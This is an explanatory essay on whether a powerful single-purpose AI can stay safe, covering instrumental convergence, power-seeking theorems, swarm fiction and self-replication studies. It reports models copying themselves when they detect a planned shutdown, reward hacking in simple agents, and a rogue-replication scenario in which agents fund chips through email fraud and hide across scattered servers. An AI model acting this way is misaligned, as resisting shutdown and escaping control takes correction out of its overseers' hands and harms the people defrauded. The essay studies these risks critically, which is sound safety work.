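# Can a powerful AI built for a single purpose stay safe?

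## What it means for an AI to have a single purpose

A single-purpose AI is a system that people build, or direct, to do one thing. Until a few years ago, nearly all working AI fit that description. A chess program played chess, a spam filter sorted mail, and nobody had much reason to ask what "one purpose" meant. The phrase becomes confusing when the system is powerful, perhaps more capable than the people who run it, because some writers on AI safety use it to describe a danger and others use it to describe a safeguard.

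The worry about an AI with a single aim is that it would have nothing to weigh against that aim, and so no reason to stop. It would gather resources and copy itself, becoming a homogenising swarm, a population of near-identical copies that turns whatever it reaches into more copies or into its one product. Science fiction usually calls this a "hegemonising swarm".

The safeguard is a purpose-bounded system, meaning an AI limited by design to one purpose, whether through its abilities, its goal or its remit. A program that can only forecast the weather could not seize a power grid. Proposals for "tool AI", which would answer questions or run calculations but not act on the world by itself, start from roughly the same idea.

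The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because they tend to mean different properties by "single purpose". The phrase can refer to at least four properties, and a system can have one without another.

### Four properties behind one phrase

An AI is narrow in ability if it can do only one kind of task, however well, and general if it can do most kinds of intellectual task. A chess program that beats every living player is still narrow. It is not always obvious what counts as one kind of task. Developers first train language models to predict the next word of a text, and models that became good at this could also translate, write programs and draft passable legal documents. A system that starts with one training task can therefore become general.

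An AI has a single final goal if it pursues only one thing for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with something else, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Only an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to bring about a result, has goals in this sense. A single final goal doesn't limit what an agent may need to know or do. Making one company rich, for example, may require accounting, law, chemistry and persuasion. Much of the alarm about single goals is based on instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental goals, such as getting money and staying in operation.

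Whether an AI has a single purpose depends partly on how its goals are counted. An agent that pursues ten things, each with its own weight, can count as having one goal, which is to make the weighted total as large as possible. People worry about an AI whose goal gives no weight to most of what humans value.

An AI system has a limited remit when its operators authorise it to perform only certain tasks and actions and to use only certain resources. Operators can instruct the system to stay within these limits, or they can enforce them by withholding passwords and network connections. Similarly, an employer can tell a bookkeeper hired to file tax returns not to read the personnel files, and can also lock the files in a cabinet. Neither method changes what the system would be able to do if it had access.

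A stopping point is a result after which the system has nothing left to do. "Win this game" has one, but "make as much money as possible" does not, since any sum could be larger. A task is troubling when it has no stopping point and also always rewards getting more. Some endless tasks don't reward getting more. For example, a thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees never finishes, but it never needs more than a modest supply of heat.

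### Five cases

A system can have some of the four properties and lack others, as five cases show. Two are familiar programs that each do one thing extremely well. The others are an imaginary AI that makes paperclips, a computer worm, and a general language model told to do one job.

| Case | Narrow ability | Single final goal | Limited remit | Stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes | Yes, within the game | Yes: legal moves | Yes: the game ends |
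| Protein-structure predictor | Yes | None | Yes | Yes: one prediction |
| Paperclip maximiser (imaginary) | No | Yes | None that binds it | No |
| Computer worm | Yes | None in the full sense | No | Usually not |
| General language model told to do one job | No | Disputed | Yes, by instruction | Depends on the job |

A chess program is a simple agent. It chooses moves over many turns in order to win, and it pursues instrumental goals such as capturing the queen or controlling the centre. Its goal is as single-minded as that of any AI in the frightening stories, since no consideration except winning affects its moves. Yet people do not worry about it. The program is safe because its ability is narrow, and having a single goal adds nothing to that safety. Its model of the game covers only a board of sixty-four squares and contains nothing that corresponds to a plug, so it cannot stop its opponent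 from unplugging it.

AlphaFold, a system from the AI company Google DeepMind, is the best-known protein-structure predictor. A user supplies the sequence of amino acids that make up a protein, and the program estimates the three-dimensional shape the chain folds into. It does this better than any unaided person could, but it does not carry out a series of actions or steer towards a particular state of the world. Training adjusted the network to reduce its errors, but the finished network does not act to reduce them further, for example by acquiring a laboratory. Any purpose belongs to the people who use it. Their purposes may be bad, and none of the four properties removes that risk.

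The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Nick Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. It would not need to hate people to do this, because they would be in its way and made of material it could use. Its makers may well have given it a limited job, perhaps running one factory, but the thought experiment supposes that it is capable enough to act outside those limits.

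Giving an AI a goal with a definite end might not make it safe, because the end point doesn't limit what the AI uses up before reaching it. The *Paperclip maximizer* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place, gives the example of a general AI whose goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. More computing power always helps until the AI solves it, so the AI might turn all available matter into computers.

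A computer worm is a program that spreads across a network from machine to machine without anyone opening it. It is about as narrow as software gets, and most worms make no real choices because they follow a fixed script. Yet a worm can make working copies of itself that go on to copy themselves. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread to thousands of computers. He had tried to limit its copying by having it check whether a machine was already running a copy. But in case administrators tried to fool the worm with a false answer, he had it ignore the result one time in seven. That was enough for copies to build up until machines slowed to a standstill. The worm suggests that narrowness alone does not make a program safe, since its only ability was to spread.

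The last case is the closest to what AI companies now sell. A railway company takes a general language model and instructs it to answer questions about timetables. Another customer instructs the same model to review contracts. The model has the same general abilities in both jobs, and only its instructions differ. If the operator also lets it act over many steps, by searching files or sending messages, it becomes an agent with an assigned task. Researchers disagree about whether it pursues that task, or anything else, for its own sake. Some tasks, such as translating a letter, have a stopping point, but others, such as keeping customers happy, do not.

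People describe both the protein-structure predictor and the paperclip maximiser as AI built for a single purpose, but the two differ in every column of the table. An argument that moves from one to the other without naming the property it relies on is therefore flawed. AlphaFold is harmless because it is a narrow system that pursues nothing, so its harmlessness doesn't show that a single-purpose superintelligence would be safe. Likewise, the paperclip maximiser would be lethal because it is a general agent with an endless goal, so it doesn't show that having a single purpose makes an AI dangerous.

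### Where the picture of the swarm comes from

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks used the phrase "hegemonising swarm" in several of his novels about the Culture, an interstellar civilisation in which people live alongside far more intelligent AIs. His swarms exist to convert as much of the universe as possible into more of themselves. They are a more sophisticated version of grey goo, a hypothetical disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the living world. In *Surface Detail* (2010), outbreaks are common enough that the swarms have a nickname, "hegswarms", and the Culture has a specialist service, Restoria, to contain them. Banks's characters also use the term as an insult for civilisations, typically young ones, that are bent on conquest. The term makes the Culture uneasy because it interferes in other societies to improve them and does not want to become a swarm itself.

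Banks (1994) thought it ridiculous that an AI would want to fill the universe with copies of itself. In *A Few Notes on the Culture*, an essay posted that August on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, he granted that somebody could build a self-copying "Von Neumann machine", named after the mathematician John von Neumann, and that its copies could eventually fill the universe unless something stopped it. But he argued that interest comes from meeting the unknown, and that a universe in which uniformity has replaced diversity has nothing unknown left in it, so an AI would find the idea mad and, worse, boring. He allowed that such machines might turn up now and then, "probably by accident rather than design", but he expected them to fare badly against opponents with a "more rounded wit", who would alter the machine's software a little and make friends with it.

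The argument is charming, but it depends entirely on what the AI is like. Banks explained that the Culture's AIs want to live, to experience and to understand because their designers made them so. Boredom would give such a mind a reason to avoid endless copying, but not an agent whose one final goal is the number of copies, because that agent gives variety no weight. The essay makes a decent case for building AIs with broad tastes, but it does not show that an AI without them would acquire them. Its concession about accidents also allows for the outcome that worries people.

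Contributors to Orion's Arm, a collaborative online science-fiction setting, also took up the idea. The setting's encyclopaedia has an entry on the *Aggressive Self-replicating Swarm*, also called an "Aggressive or Coercive Hegemonising Swarm". It describes self-copying swarms of sentient AIs that set out to convert as much of the universe as possible into themselves by force or coercion. Non-sentient swarms are called grey or black goo. The entry also applies the term loosely to militant human empires, such as that of the conquistadors in Central America. A companion note on "monopathic" swarms acknowledges that people use that label for expanding empires, but says it properly belongs only to homogeneous swarms, intelligent or not. The distinction matters because people in a conquering empire still disagree with one another, unlike the members of a swarm in the strict sense.

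Limits on self-copying appear in the Eldraeverse, the setting of Alistair Young's stories, where citizens can duplicate their own minds. In a comment thread, Young and a reader (Young and Specialist290, 2016) discussed "autohegemonization", an item on a fictional government's list of matters to regulate. The word means copying yourself repeatedly in an attempt to outcompete everyone else and fill the universe. Young said that a certain amount of copying is harmless in his world, but he gave two reasons for concern even when it falls far short of that extreme. A population in which many people share the same genes and ideas has serious public-health problems, and political parties in some of his states try to win elections by duplicating their voters, which only requires that each copy get a vote.

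Bostrom's paperclip maximiser comes from philosophy, and its final goal is different from that of a hegemonising swarm, which exists to make more copies of itself. For the paperclip maximiser, copying itself would be at most an instrumental goal, a way to make more paperclips. If another arrangement, such as one enormous machine, made more, it would have no reason to copy itself. Both can end in a homogenising swarm, but the paperclip maximiser can do so even if its makers never intended it to copy itself.

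*Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a later reference entry on the idea, explains that the goal serves as an illustration because nobody is likely to build such an AI and because paperclips carry little emotional charge, unlike curing cancer or winning wars. Readers can therefore focus on the structure of the goal instead of arguing about whether it is worthy. A goal that sounds kinder would not necessarily be safer. In another example from the LessWrong Wiki, an AI that must increase the number of smiles, as a stand-in for human happiness, might rearrange human faces to produce them.

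None of this fiction is evidence, because a novelist decides what the machines do. Banks chose to make his Minds good company and his swarms a nuisance. The stories provide a vivid picture and some vocabulary. A thought experiment is a little more useful, since its conclusion follows if its assumptions hold, but it cannot show that any real system will have an endless final goal and the ability to pursue it against resistance.

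Three questions remain that a story cannot settle. The first is whether a powerful AI with one purpose would expand, and whether it would do so by copying itself. The second is whether limits on its abilities, goal or remit can prevent this and continue to do so as the system grows more capable. The third is whether states could agree on such limits, since a treaty needs terms that inspectors can check, and a final goal is much harder to inspect than a data center.

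## Why one goal might lead to unlimited expansion

The best-known argument that a powerful AI with one goal would expand starts from a chess robot. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that an AI with a harmless goal can still be harmful, because advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and gather resources unless their designers take steps to prevent it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk on the paper, he predicted that a sufficiently capable chess robot, able to reason about the world beyond the board, would resist anyone who tried to unplug it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) argues that a robot whose goal is to play good chess can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Omohundro reported that some people at his lectures angrily disputed this idea.

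Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the argument its standard form, which combines two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence could still have the goal of counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things help with almost any final goal. Bostrom listed five: staying in operation, keeping that goal unchanged, reasoning better, having better technology, and having more resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, compares this to driving, since drivers have many destinations but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel.

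Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom numbered the steps, but the case for unlimited expansion needs five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by their expected effect on one goal.
2. More of the goal is always better, or more certainty of having achieved it is.
3. Resources and continued operation help with almost any goal.
4. The system is able to obtain them.
5. Nothing stops it, whether other people, rival machines or something else that it values.

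If all five premises hold, the system keeps taking resources until none are left within reach. Most of the mathematical work has been on the third premise, but the conclusion depends at least as much on the others.

### Choosing actions for the sake of one goal

Omohundro's reason for expecting AIs to act this way comes from economics. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, paying for every trip, and never be better off by its own standards. According to the expected utility theorem, an agent can avoid all such losses only if it acts as though it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chooses the action with the highest average utility given its beliefs. Omohundro thought that competitors would push machines to behave this way by exploiting their inconsistencies. He also expected a self-improving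 AI to remove weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet.

Bostrom was less sure about the pressure to be consistent, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever swindler, or that has a policy of refusing bets, loses little by being inconsistent and saves some effort. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also doubts that optimisation must produce utility maximisers, though he assumes them in his proofs because most of the technical literature does. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, objects more bluntly that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the moves it searches through. That is true of chess programs, but the objection doesn't apply to a system that makes plans about the wider world.

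Language models fall in between. Tarsney points out that they are not especially agentic until developers add software that carries out the models' plans and feeds back the results. How well the first premise describes an AI therefore depends largely on what its developers choose to build, and they can make money by building systems that act without supervision.

The goal also has to last, since expansion takes time. Bostrom argued that an agent would guard its final goal against change, because a future self with a different goal would not pursue the present one. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires and did find a bias towards keeping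 them, as Bostrom had conjectured.

### Why enough might never be enough

Some goals, such as making paperclips, have no upper limit. The second premise also covers goals that look finite, because an agent can never be entirely certain that it has succeeded. Bostrom's example is an AI that must make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to recount them, and then to check the count. Each check would be less useful than the last, but the AI would keep checking as long as it gave up nothing it cared about and had nothing better to do.

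Bostrom applied the same reasoning to territory. A superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still use the rest of the universe to build computers that work out how best to run that planet, and to add defences around it. These benefits might be slight, but expansion would also take few of the AI's resources. It would only need to make one successful spacecraft that could build copies of itself from local materials, and the copies would continue the expansion. He expected the result to be a sphere of machinery growing outwards at some fraction of the speed of light.

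An agent with steeply diminishing returns expands without limit only if the downsides of expanding shrink at least as fast as the benefits. Bostrom stated this condition explicitly, but popular versions of the story tend to omit it.

### The value of keeping options open

A small calculation shows why resources and survival might be useful to agents with very different goals. An agent has two possible actions. The first leads to a single outcome, such as being switched off. The second lets the agent later pick any one of k other outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent values, so suppose that the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, which makes ties negligible.

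There are k + 1 outcomes, and each is equally likely to be the one the agent values most. The first action is best only if its one outcome is the favourite, which has probability 1/(k + 1). The second action is therefore best with probability k/(k + 1). That is 50% when k = 1, 67% when k = 2, 90% when k = 9 and 99% when k = 99. The agent keeps its options open because its favourite outcome is probably among them, even if it does not value freedom or survival for their own sake.

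Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved a much more general result. They worked with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of an agent that moves between states over many steps and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 fixes how much the agent cares about later rewards: a reward t steps away counts for γ to the power t of its face value. They measured the power of a state s by how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

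POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front keeps the total from growing without bound as γ approaches 1.

Their illustration is a tiny world with three exits from the starting point. One leads to shutdown, a state the agent can never leave. Another leads to a room on the right with two places, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The last leads to a similar room on the left, except that the agent cannot stay in one of its two places. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The left-hand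 room falls between those values because the agent can collect the reward from one of its places only every other step.

The theorem doesn't require random rewards. It applies to any assignment of rewards to states, and to every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, then at least as many shufflings give more power to the state with more options as to the other. A companion result extends this to actions, under some conditions on which states the agent can reach. In the small world, at least as many shufflings favour going right as going left, and shutdown does worse than either.

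Turner and colleagues concluded that, in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make avoiding shutdown the agent's best option. They conjectured, but did not prove, that agents who care enough about the distant future would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They made no claim about when such behaviour might become plausible in practice, and their theory covers only perfectly optimal behaviour, which no trained system achieves.

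### Counting outcomes and shuffling values

The 90% in the small example depends on treating the nine outcomes as separate chances at the best result. The advantage disappears if the outcomes are nearly the same. If the agent values all nine identically, it has only two values to compare, and the second action is best half the time.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave, and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By the theorem, most reward functions then favour Dreamland. This would seem to imply that we could make an AI safe by giving it enough harmless options.

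Nobody believes an agent would prefer Dreamland just because it contains more states. A sensible agent would notice that those states hardly differ and value them about equally. But then a count of states can't predict what an agent will do until someone explains which differences matter to it. If a large network of dull states is no more attractive than one, modeling shutdown as a single state tells us little about whether an agent would avoid it. I think this weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, because having money or working machinery opens up futures that differ in ways that matter for many goals, and it is hard to say the same of counting sheep.

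Thorstad also objects to the shuffling, because an agent acts on the values it has. An agent in the small world that values shutdown at 3, each place on the left at 2 and each place on the right at 1 will shut itself down. If the values of shutdown and one of the right-hand places were swapped, it would go right. Most such swaps favour staying on, but they matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with the swapped values. Thorstad compares the agent to a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates more rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

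### How far power helps with every goal

Gallow assumed for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random, and still found less convergence than Bostrom had claimed. His agent is biased towards keeping its desires and towards choices that leave less to chance. Thorstad reports that Gallow also found some tendency to preserve options, but that Gallow doubts this would lead an AI to disempower people, because a world with fewer other agents may offer fewer possibilities. Gallow also warns against making the claim that power is useful true by definition. If "power" means the ability to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then of course it is useful, but knowing this doesn't help us predict what an AI will do.

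Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a related difficulty. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means for something to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that the leading accounts can support the dangerous version of Bostrom's conclusion.

Tarsney's paper is partly a reply to the sceptics, and it gives the most careful statement of what survives their objections. He models an agent's choices as a tree whose branches end in outcomes, and counts the agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over those outcomes. He treats its utilities as random in the weak sense that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of values is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. If one branch offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to take it. If the branch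 widens the agent's range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to take it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome.

Real choices seldom look like that, because each path usually closes off some options that another would keep open. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer. In a version of his construction with four outcomes, an agent in the first position can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which position is more powerful depends on what the agent wants. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result, while the second gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent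 that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3.

The third premise is therefore true in a limited form. More of an all-purpose resource is useful for nearly any goal if an AI can get it without trade-offs. When there are trade-offs, we need to know something about the AI's goal to predict whether it will seek more.

### Obtaining the resources

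An AI's temptation to seek power depends on how much it could gain. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no utility maximiser would prefer any other position to it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An AI with a good chance of getting it would be tempted under most goals, unless it already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would set its goal back badly. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict relatively little in a world of many strong rivals, where even the most powerful actor controls little and trying to gain more is dangerous.

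Bostrom made similar exceptions to his picture of endless colonisation, which assumes what he calls a singleton, here a superintelligence with no serious opposition. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI that lacks easy ways to gather and use resources, and an AI that arrives late may find that others have already taken everything. He added that nobody yet understood how a superintelligence would behave if it were unsure whether it had powerful rivals.

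In the small example, the benefit of having more options can also shrink quickly. With values uniform between 0 and 1, a single outcome is worth 0.5 on average, the best of nine is worth 0.9, and the best of ninety-nine is worth 0.99. An agent choosing between a set of nine and a separate set of ninety-nine would take the larger set about 92% of the time if neither required giving anything up. Yet the larger set is worth only 0.09 more on average, so the agent would often decline it if it required a modest sacrifice. The high percentages measure how often an agent would prefer more options, not how much it would give up, or make others give up, to have them. Value in this example can't exceed 1, but there is no such limit for a goal that grows in proportion to resources, such as the number of paperclips.

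Taking resources also harms people only if they lose what the AI gains. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that any one of them could choose the toppings by speaking up. Each friend has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. But when agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's gain in power comes at least partly at the others' expense. Competition for land, energy and computers would presumably work this way.

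### Competing considerations

Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that many agents will pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

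An AI might dislike seizing power so much that this outweighs the benefits. Tarsney accepts that this possibility would rule out any guarantee about what an agent will do. But he notes that someone who knows nothing about the agent's values has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it. The disagreement is about whether people can expect to know something about an AI's values before they switch it on.

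### Trained systems are not random draws

Developers influence an AI's goals by selecting training data, rewarding some behaviour and penalising other behaviour, and discarding systems that perform badly, so those goals are not random. Thorstad argues that an intelligent system with reasonable training would not need anything close to perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. Tarsney says he has given no reason to treat the goals of actual AIs as random, and he leaves open whether aligning them will be difficult.

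But a goal that is far from random can still differ from the one the developers wanted. Thorstad reviews several examples from experiments with simple systems. In one, researchers rewarded an agent for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed watering, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. In another, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the top of the red brick when it let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall. In both cases, the researchers used a single measurement as a proxy for what they wanted, and the system learned an easier way to improve the measurement.

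Other systems learned a goal that worked in training but failed elsewhere. An agent that had to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained to harvest trees where they were plentiful, learned to chop as fast as possible, and it deforested the new environment researchers moved it to. This second agent comes closest to the behaviour in the stories, since it kept taking a resource after this stopped being useful. But neither agent tried to prevent its own shutdown or acquire resources outside its task, and Thorstad is right that such cases fall far short of what the argument for catastrophe requires.

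He thinks language models are less prone to such errors because they understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It proposed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, a scenario the computer scientist Stuart Russell had used as a warning. The model refused, explaining that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering.

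This was one informal conversation, not an experiment. It tested what a model would say when a questioner named the atrocity and asked for an opinion. An agent working through a long task gets no such prompt, and its conduct there, including in the incidents of 2026, is better evidence. Understanding a moral reason is also different from acting on it. Under the orthogonality thesis, a system could describe human values accurately and give them no weight. But the exchange is evidence against the older assumption that an AI would take its instructions completely literally because it didn't understand what people meant.

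### Whether having a single goal matters

Thorstad gave GPT-4o one aim, but its answer also drew on others he had not mentioned. Telling a system to pursue a single goal evidently does not ensure that it has only one final goal, and its other aims may keep its behaviour acceptable.

Mathematically, however, it makes almost no difference whether an AI has one goal or many, because a weighted total of many goals counts as one. Turner and colleagues' theorem and Tarsney's proofs hold equally if the utility function combines two goals or two hundred. A robot whose goals are to play chess, checkers and backgammon has as much reason to keep itself plugged in as one whose only goal is to play chess.

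A goal that conflicts with taking resources from people would restrain the AI if that goal had enough weight. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for the case where it has too little. An agent may value people's freedom but be able to achieve so much of something else that the other thing outweighs it. Suppose an agent gives people's control over their own affairs a fixed value of a million points, and each paperclip one point. It will leave people alone as long as overriding them would gain it less than a million paperclips. With a large enough factory, it would override them even though its values hadn't changed. If the total value it placed on paperclips could never exceed half a million points, it would leave people alone however large the factory was.

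## How a self-copying system could spread

An AI with a reason to expand could buy land or hire people, but software can usually expand most cheaply by copying itself. A new copy needs no training and starts with the same abilities and goal as the original. News reports use "self-replicating AI" for several different achievements, some of them decades old.

### Four stages of self-replication

A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with access to the disk can copy the file that holds them, but the copy does nothing until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware.

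Starting a working copy is harder. The new machine needs enough memory, software to run the model, and usually a harness, which is the program that carries out the model's commands and feeds back the results. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) require the copy to be able to do everything the original can and to keep running when someone switches the original off.

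A working copy may still not produce more copies. To do so, it needs access to another machine and a goal or instruction that leads it to try. Only a system whose copies can copy themselves in turn is fully self-replicating.

Even then, the copies may not last. A population sustains itself if new copies appear at least as fast as people remove old ones, and a homogenising swarm would have to keep this up against determined opposition. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether a system could do this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a modest step, a simulation in which an automated process periodically scales down an agent's services to free up resources.

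Many AI agents can run at once without any of them having copied itself. For example, OpenAI itself started the hundreds of agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

### From von Neumann's machines to grey goo

In the late 1940s John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. His answer relied on giving the machine a description of itself, as Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. The machine follows the description to build a new machine, then copies the description into it. Without the second step, the new machine would work but could not reproduce.

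In *Engines of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, applied the idea of self-copying to machines the size of molecules. He imagined one that copies itself every thousand seconds in a bottle of chemicals. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion. With unlimited chemicals, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days, but the bottle would run out long before then. He also warned that tough replicators able to feed on living matter could reduce the biosphere to dust in days, the "grey goo" scenario of later fiction.

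In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators* (2000), Robert Freitas calculated limits on how fast tiny self-copying machines could consume living matter. Breaking down living matter takes energy and releases heat, so fast replicators would warm the planet enough for people to notice. He estimated that replicators slow enough to add only about 4°C to global temperatures would need roughly 20 months to consume the biosphere, giving watchful authorities time to respond.

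Drexler later decided that nobody needed replicators. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that self-replicating machines are needlessly complicated for manufacturing. They said a desktop factory with specialised machines in fixed places could make the same products and could not replicate out of control. This removes the commercial reason to build a replicator, but not the military one.

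Much the same is true of software. A company that wants a million copies of its model can start them from its own control system, so the model never needs the ability to copy anything. Software that spreads also leaves traces, but in network traffic and electricity use instead of heat.

### Copies made and copies removed

A simple model of growth makes the dispute over containment easier to follow. Suppose each copy makes b new copies a week on average, and people remove d copies a week for each one that exists. Starting from N0 copies, the number after t weeks is

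N(t) = N0 · e^((b − d)t)

With b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the population doubles about every 3.5 weeks, since ln 2 / 0.2 ≈ 3.5. A hundred copies would become more than three million in a year. If defenders raise d to 0.4, the exponent turns negative and the population halves about every seven weeks, so a hundred copies would fall to one in about 46 weeks.

The defenders therefore have to keep removing copies faster than new ones appear, but they don't have to prevent all copying or find every copy at once. Luck also matters while there are few copies. If each copy's fate is independent of the others', a population that starts with a single copy dies out with probability d/b, or one in three when b = 0.3 and d = 0.1. For a population that starts with ten copies, the chance is one in 59,049, so an outbreak is much easier to end before it has spread.

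The number of copies can't grow exponentially for long, because copies need chips and chips cost money. If there is room for K copies, and copying slows in proportion to the room already taken, a population of N copies grows by bN(1 − N/K) − dN per week. Here b is the weekly copying rate per copy when there is ample room, and d is the fraction of copies lost each week. Growth stops at N = K(1 − d/b). With b = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the copies would fill two-thirds of the available room.

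For copies that rent their machines, K depends on income. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for the single chip that one of its smaller models needs at $1 to $2 an hour. An income of $1 million a week would therefore support about 3,000 to 6,000 copies. Copies on stolen machines pay no rent, so their K is the number of suitable machines they can break into.

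### Rogue replication, step by step

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do, described how copies of a model might spread beyond anyone's control. The scenario starts when the developer of a capable model publishes its weights, a thief steals them, or the model itself copies them out of the developer's systems.

The agents then need an income. METR estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5% of the market for email fraud that tricks businesses into sending payments to criminals. They would spend the money on chips to run more copies of themselves. Sellers may check customers' identities, but METR thought agents could get around basic checks or buy ordinary gaming hardware. To avoid shutdown, the agents might scatter across many small, hidden groups of computers.

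METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication, but did not prioritize the scenario in its own work. The income estimate is the weakest part of its analysis. The size of a criminal market doesn't show that AI agents could take 5% of it from human criminals who also use AI, while banks and police try to stop both.

AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's policy at first listed autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that doesn't delay releases.

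### What the tests show

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two freely available models a harness and told each to copy itself on the computer where it was already running. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B-Instruct in five of ten. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model while trying to clear the way for the copy.

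The same group's 2025 study covered 32 models, and 11 of them made at least one working copy of themselves in ten trials. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion weights and could run on a personal computer. The success rate rose from 10% at 14 billion weights to 70% at 123 billion. Pan and colleagues also reported runs in which a system working on an unrelated task came across signs of a planned shutdown and copied itself without being told to.

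"Surpassed the red line" is a strong phrase for what happened, because in the main tests the researchers told the systems to copy themselves, gave them the files and provided a machine they could reach. The systems did not have to pay for hardware, and nobody was trying to stop them. The studies do show that a model can work out the installation and fix problems along the way, which an ordinary copying script can't do. That is good evidence for the second stage, a working copy. In the 2024 study, the two systems also passed the instruction on to a copy, which then replicated, but still on the experimenters' computer.

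In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the skills separately with RepliBench, which covers obtaining resources, getting hold of the weights, setting up on new hardware and staying in operation. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. Separate scores can overstate how well a system would do at completing every step in a row. If each of five steps works 80% of the time, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

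AISI later reported that models' success rate on its replication tests had risen from about 5% to about 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests took place in controlled settings, and the institute warned against assuming that models would do as well in real conditions. It also saw no model try to replicate spontaneously.

Air and her co-authors, most of them at Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, combined the steps. They told an agent to break into a server they had made vulnerable and leave a working model and harness there. The agent had to find the weakness itself, without human help once it had started.

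| Model | Weights it copied | Attempts, leaving out refusals | Working copies |
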